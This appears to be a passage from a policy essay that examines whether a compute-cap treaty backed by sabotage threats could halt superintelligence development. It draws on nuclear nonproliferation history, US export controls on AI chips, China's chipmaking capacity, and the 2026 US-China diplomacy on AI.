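Abecassis thinks automated research is about the last point at which anyone could react, because some researchers expect the remaining steps to take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put those steps at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds for acting. But Abecassis finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state is supposed to gain access by threatening sabotage but needs that access to know when to carry out the threat.

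A compute treaty could replace this vague line with a number, such as the training limit in the MIRI draft. A number would be much clearer, and setting it that low would leave more time to act. But a modest cluster could cross the limit before anyone had found the cluster, and a holdout might doubt that anyone would go to war over such an ordinary training run.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

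Developers monitor a model's performance and save copies throughout training. If hackers corrupt a run, the developer can return to an earlier copy and lose only the work since then. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

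A RAND Corporation team led by Iskander Rehman raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because stopping voluntarily means losing much the same thing as it would lose if it continued and was sabotaged.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends partly on how much worse being sabotaged is than stopping voluntarily. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that sabotage prevents it, and L the extra loss from being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily. On average, continuing is worthwhile if (1 − p)V is greater than pL. If L is zero, any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. If V is 100 and L is 5, sabotage must work more than 95% of the time to deter the project, but if L is also 100, it need only work more than half the time (author's arithmetic). The calculation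 leaves out the risk of losing control of the AI, which would make continuing less attractive to a government that took that risk seriously.

Sabotage that only delays a project therefore has to come with a larger penalty. Abecassis agrees but finds this worrying, because the larger penalties are attacks on things other than AI, and such attacks are much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state expecting sabotage would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and might choose less provocative methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence for decades would need to do more than slow it.

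### Escalation and earlier red lines

The state making the threat may itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might expect this and ignore their threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project beforehand, so it does not depend on surviving a first strike or proving who was responsible. They expect gradual responses to give both sides chances to back down, but concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' models. Another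 MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists mutual sabotage among the scenarios that carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Abecassis would keep the deterrence but move the red lines much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states can see a chip factory or a very large data centre more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and destroying one would set a project back further than corrupting a training run. But earlier red lines would also delay the benefits of advanced AI. He suggests studying how to combine threats with incentives and believable promises to share those benefits.

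Threats would work best against states that have not started building. A small state would exceed the coalition's limit only if it assembled a large cluster. China and several middle powers already have large data centres, so the coalition would be demanding that they give something up. That is usually harder than persuading a state not to start, because the leaders have to back down publicly.

### The nuclear holdouts

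In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that states can hold back a dangerous technology without a world dictatorship.

Suppliers deserve part of the credit. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. In 1992 the group began to require international inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, even if the buyer had not joined the NPT.

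Threats to withdraw support also worked on states that depended on the United States. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, and Taiwan shut down its weapons programme in 1988. Such successes get less attention than failures because a government that gives in early never faces sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan are now essential to the AI chip supply chain and still rely on American protection, so similar pressure might work on them again.

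India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three kept their weapons. American policy towards Pakistan shows how hard it is to maintain sanctions against a useful partner. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear work, restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both, then lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in response to an earlier Indian test, exempted India from its inspection rule. India had agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors but not its military ones.

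A middle power with a large market might hope for the same treatment from a compute coalition. If it refused to sign for long enough and became a valuable enough partner, the members might trade with it and let it keep its chips.

A threat works only if the target expects to be safer after complying. North Korea, which had no large market to offer, left the NPT in 2003, and the UN sanctions that followed its 2006 nuclear test have made it poorer without making it disarm. Enforcement has also weakened. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations. North Korean officials have pointed to Libya as a reason not to disarm. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fell to a NATO-backed uprising in 2011.

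### What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

Israel destroyed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981. Yudkowsky believes Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the raid led Saddam Hussein to put far more money and staff into a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and that defeat and the inspections ended the programme. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the effort more serious.

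Syria is the clearest success. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it. The country was weak, had a single visible target and relied on North Korean help for its programme.

Iran had learned from Osirak to spread out its facilities and put some underground. Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment only temporarily. A 2015 agreement limited the programme in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left it in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. The attacks did heavy damage, but Iran then restricted inspections. At the end of 2025 Iran was still a party to the NPT, and inspectors could not verify what had happened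 to about 440 kilograms of its uranium enriched to 60%.

The strikes delayed the targeted programmes in at least some of these cases, but afterwards outsiders knew less about what remained in Iraq and Iran. A coalition that bombed a data centre would face the same problem if the owner had moved some of the chips beforehand.

### Chips compared with uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because the supply of each limits what a state can build. Chips are easier to control in that they are harder to make. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all learned to enrich uranium despite foreign opposition, but none of them can make a leading AI chip.

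Software removes much of that advantage. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but one that steals a trained model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The owner can also keep copies of a trained model in several places, so an airstrike would have to come before training finishes. If a coalition waits for proof that a project is dangerous, it may be too late to destroy it.

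Inspection is also harder for AI than for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same outside. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is dangerous. A treaty that counts compute avoids part of this problem because inspectors can count chips, but algorithms keep improving, so the same number of chips can do more over time.

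### Law and credibility

The UN Charter bans both the use of force and the threat of it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal and for the protective actions in the MIRI draft, which deter only if the members announce them in advance. A commenter on a repost of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorised force against an outsider that had not attacked first, and said the Osirak raid was no legal precedent. Israel had claimed the raid was self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter.

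States have nevertheless carried out such attacks. But a state that breaks the law this way loses support, and coalition members whose bases or intelligence it needs may be less willing to help. Sanctions are much easier to justify, because governments are generally free to stop trading with a country unless they have promised otherwise. Cyber sabotage falls in between. Many lawyers would treat a cyberattack that destroyed equipment as a use of force, but they have not settled how the rule applies to one that only spoiled a training run.

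**A small state without nuclear weapons** would have good reason to believe a threat from a coalition that included the United States and China. It could not defend a large data centre against the coalition, and sanctions would hurt it far more than the coalition's members. The coalition's main difficulty would be finding a small, hidden cluster.

North Korea has few AI chips but, according to Yudkowsky, around 50 nuclear bombs. If it ran an illegal data centre, he would have the United States and China warn that they would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack that its government could not survive. He may be right, but South Korea and Japan would bear much of the risk and might oppose the strike.

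A middle power would often have reason to think the coalition was bluffing about using force. The Netherlands belongs to NATO and South Korea hosts American troops, so the United States would be threatening countries it has promised to defend. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons. Trade restrictions are a more believable threat against all of these countries, provided the coalition's members can agree to bear the cost.

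**The United States or China** could respond to an airstrike by starting a nuclear war, and either would worry that giving in to one ultimatum would invite more. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people still regard AI training as normal and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and compare it to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until then, either country is most likely to believe threats of espionage and covert sabotage, but these are also the easiest for a project to recover from.

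## Could China be persuaded or forced to accept limits?

Bombing Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war, so a coalition trying to force China into a treaty would have to rely mainly on economic pressure, especially its control of advanced chips. How strong that pressure is depends on what China can make without foreign help.

### What China can make alone

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for the year comes to about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic at roughly half the speed of an H100.

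The main limit on China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's chips use Chinese-made HBM, while half of the total use slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Epoch estimates that output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still below what Nvidia makes now.

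China also depends on foreign lithography. It has never received an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, but it imported about 180 of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. Its factories can use these to make 7-nanometre chips by printing each layer in several passes. TSMC began producing chips of that generation in 2018. China would need to build its own machines to expand production without imports.

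The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate in two ways when China might have its own EUV machines. The first uses the time the whole industry took. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, and TSMC first used the machines for 5-nanometre chips 23 years later, in 2020. China made EUV a national goal in 2015 and began serious work around 2021, and adding 23 years to those dates gives 2038 to 2044. The second compares China's best machine, a prototype reported in 2025, with similar demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before commercial 5-nanometre production.

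| Large-scale commercial use | From the industry's history | From ASML's products |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China could move faster because its engineers already know which approaches worked, some of them used to work for ASML, and the state is funding the work. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up the research but doesn't know by how much. But Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines whenever they could get better ones, which deprives the toolmakers of practice. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, several years earlier than the table suggests.

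### Far behind, but able to break the cap

Making a twenty-fifth as much compute as the leader is a severe handicap in a race to build the strongest AI. But under a treaty that caps everyone at 10^24 FLOP, China would need only enough chips to exceed the cap. The table shows how quickly small shares of each company's 2026 output could exceed it at 40% utilisation (author's arithmetic from Epoch's estimates).

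| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Huawei's output | 8,800 | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 10% of Huawei's output | 88,000 | 8 hours | 33 days |
| 10% of Nvidia's output | 2.3 million | 18 minutes | 31 hours |

The real times would be longer than these, because H100-equivalents compare chips by their specifications, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are also designed for running models, not training them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. But even if Huawei's chips performed ten times worse than the table assumes, 1% of the output would still break the cap in about a month.

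A perfect embargo on foreign memory would make little difference. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, and 1% of those would need about 24 days. Export controls can therefore keep China behind for years, perhaps into the late 2030s, but they can't hold it below a treaty limit without the Chinese government's cooperation.

### Selling chips or withholding them

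Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had given Huawei a protected home market and Chinese firms a reason to develop their own chips. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but if he is right, the controls reduce the leverage that a future treaty would need.

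The consultancy Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* agrees that the 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. But it doubts that renewed sales would keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing wants self-reliance anyway. China adopted its plan to make EUV machines seven years before the controls, which supports Rhodium's view.

The Trump administration approved sales of the H200 chip to China in December 2025. The H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, and is about twice as fast as Huawei's best chip. A January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for eligible buyers, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared ten large Chinese technology firms to buy the chip, AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* reported. But Commerce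 Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sale had gone through and that China's own policy was an obstacle, according to a Washington Times opinion article that favoured the sales.

Epoch notes that Chinese AI companies still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. But their government apparently preferred a shortage to renewed dependence. This counts against Huang's hope of keeping China on American chips, and equally against any plan to offer China those chips in exchange for signing a treaty.

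American policy has also been too changeable for a treaty meant to last decades. Washington blocked Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. It attached a 25% charge to its approval of the H200. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) says the administration held back new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. Washington then issued stricter rules in November 2026, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to parts of Southeast Asia. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* concludes that the United States has no coherent strategy for technology competition. Chinese officials who dislike the current controls could reasonably decide to wait for the next reversal.

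### What the Chinese government asks for

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It supports risk assessments and shared safety standards, with a central role for the United Nations. It also calls for building data centres and computing infrastructure faster, and for helping developing countries build their own AI. A ceiling on compute would conflict with much of this.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization when he presented the plan. A year later, the World AI Conference recorded an agreement to set it up in Shanghai. If China stayed outside a compute treaty, small states might find this organisation more attractive than the treaty, because it promises them technology and does not ask them to submit their chips for inspection.

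China objects to chip controls and to exclusive blocs such as Pax Silica. On 9 September 2026, its commerce ministry responded to the American accusations about distillation by accusing the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered talks on the basis of equality.

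That complaint would apply to some treaties more than others. A common limit on training would bind both countries equally. But if each kept its existing chips, the United States would have far more capacity for running AI models, and China could present the treaty as a way of making the monopoly permanent.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who had defended export controls after DeepSeek's success, published a plan for slowing AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". By pacing he meant allowing time to make models safe, not halting their training.

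In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He expected these measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to a passage quoted in the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, though *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that he considered the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

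China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributed a reply to the commerce ministry, but that ministry's remarks were about distillation and came three days before the essay appeared.

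Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the difficulty more usefully when she asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), does not resolve that tension. He supports coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He therefore does not advocate the kind of treaty that MIRI wants.

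His position has some logic, because a country with a longer lead can slow down more safely. But if the Chinese government reads the plan, it will see that the lead is supposed to grow before the talks make progress.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May and parted without officially announcing any concrete agreement, according to *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026), a commentary from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. By early September, China's commerce ministry was saying that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. After Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

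They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The agreement would have extended a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

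Nothing published from these meetings limits training runs or provides for counting chips. A hotline could still help a later treaty, since governments that report accidents to each other have some practice sharing embarrassing information.

### The case for winning first

Many American politicians would rather stay ahead than negotiate a limit. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that Bessent also stressed staying ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed Trump's view.

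One reason for this position is the fear that China would cheat. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw such attacks fall, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Earlier, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and went on to run a very large secret programme. Both agreements relied on trust much more than the MIRI draft does, so they are stronger evidence against a treaty without inspections than against treaties in general. Still, inspectors would have trouble finding a cluster of a thousand chips in a country the size of China.

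Supporters of a lead also see it as the best source of bargaining power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. On this view, if the United States slowed down first, it would give up the leverage it needed for a good deal. ITIF's commentary proposes judging every trade or technology deal by whether it strengthens or weakens China's key industries. An offer of chips in return for a signature would probably fail that test.

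Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that this fear rests on a misreading of China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Epoch's figures support Vagle on chips, but they do not show that the United States could safely stop alone, because Scher and colleagues estimate that its lead might last only about six months. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), goes further than Vagle, concluding that Americans and people associated with them constructed almost the whole story of China racing to superintelligence.

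*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a formal model to work out when two rivals could both hold back. Each gains if both do so, but a country that holds back alone is exposed. An example with invented scores shows why timing matters. Suppose a country scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Holding back is the better choice whenever the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. But if a secret project could win before the other side could respond, racing alone might score 4, and racing would then be better whatever the other side did.

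The paper finds that an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by another. People who want to win first are in effect betting that this time is already too short. Inspections and a low cap would lengthen it, but better algorithms would shorten it.

The same beliefs could make the United States the holdout. A president who thinks the country that wins the AI race will win overall has little reason to accept a cap that China would accept.

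### Trade as leverage

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want a mutual deal, with the United States ready to throttle trade to get it. Unlike with the present chip controls, China could end this pressure by agreeing to the deal. It has no such option when controls are meant to keep it behind indefinitely.

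The threat might not be strong enough. When Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, China answered with its own tariffs and with export controls on seven rare-earth elements used in products from smartphones to fighter jets. The two sides reached a truce in May, but China tightened its licensing again in October. Later that month, at a summit in South Korea, China paused its widest controls and the United States withdrew a rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has also reduced its dependence on the American market since Trump's first term. Any throttling would therefore hurt both countries, and American firms would lobby to end it.

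A contest essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), makes the deeper objection that economic pain does not make a state give up an interest it treats as existential. If Chinese leaders come to see advanced AI that way, throttling will fail for the same reason sanctions failed against North Korea. If they see it mainly as a source of growth, a threat to growth might work. It would probably work best as a final push towards a deal China already found tolerable.

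### Shared danger

MIRI instead expects China to join out of fear of what superintelligence would do to the country. Scher and colleagues imagine the Chinese and American governments leading the coalition together, each with that fear for its own country. China would not need to value American chips, or to trust the United States, since each could check the other's compliance independently. It also would not be accepting second place, because under a halt nobody would build superintelligence.

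This is the only approach here that gives China a reason to keep complying after American pressure fades. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the talks on AI require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The weakness is that both governments would have to believe in the danger at roughly the same time. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, but a government can worry about those risks and still want more data centres, as China's own action plan shows.

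Some people in Beijing also read the history of arms control differently. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, who favours a deal, describes telling a Chinese counterpart at a recent meeting in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".
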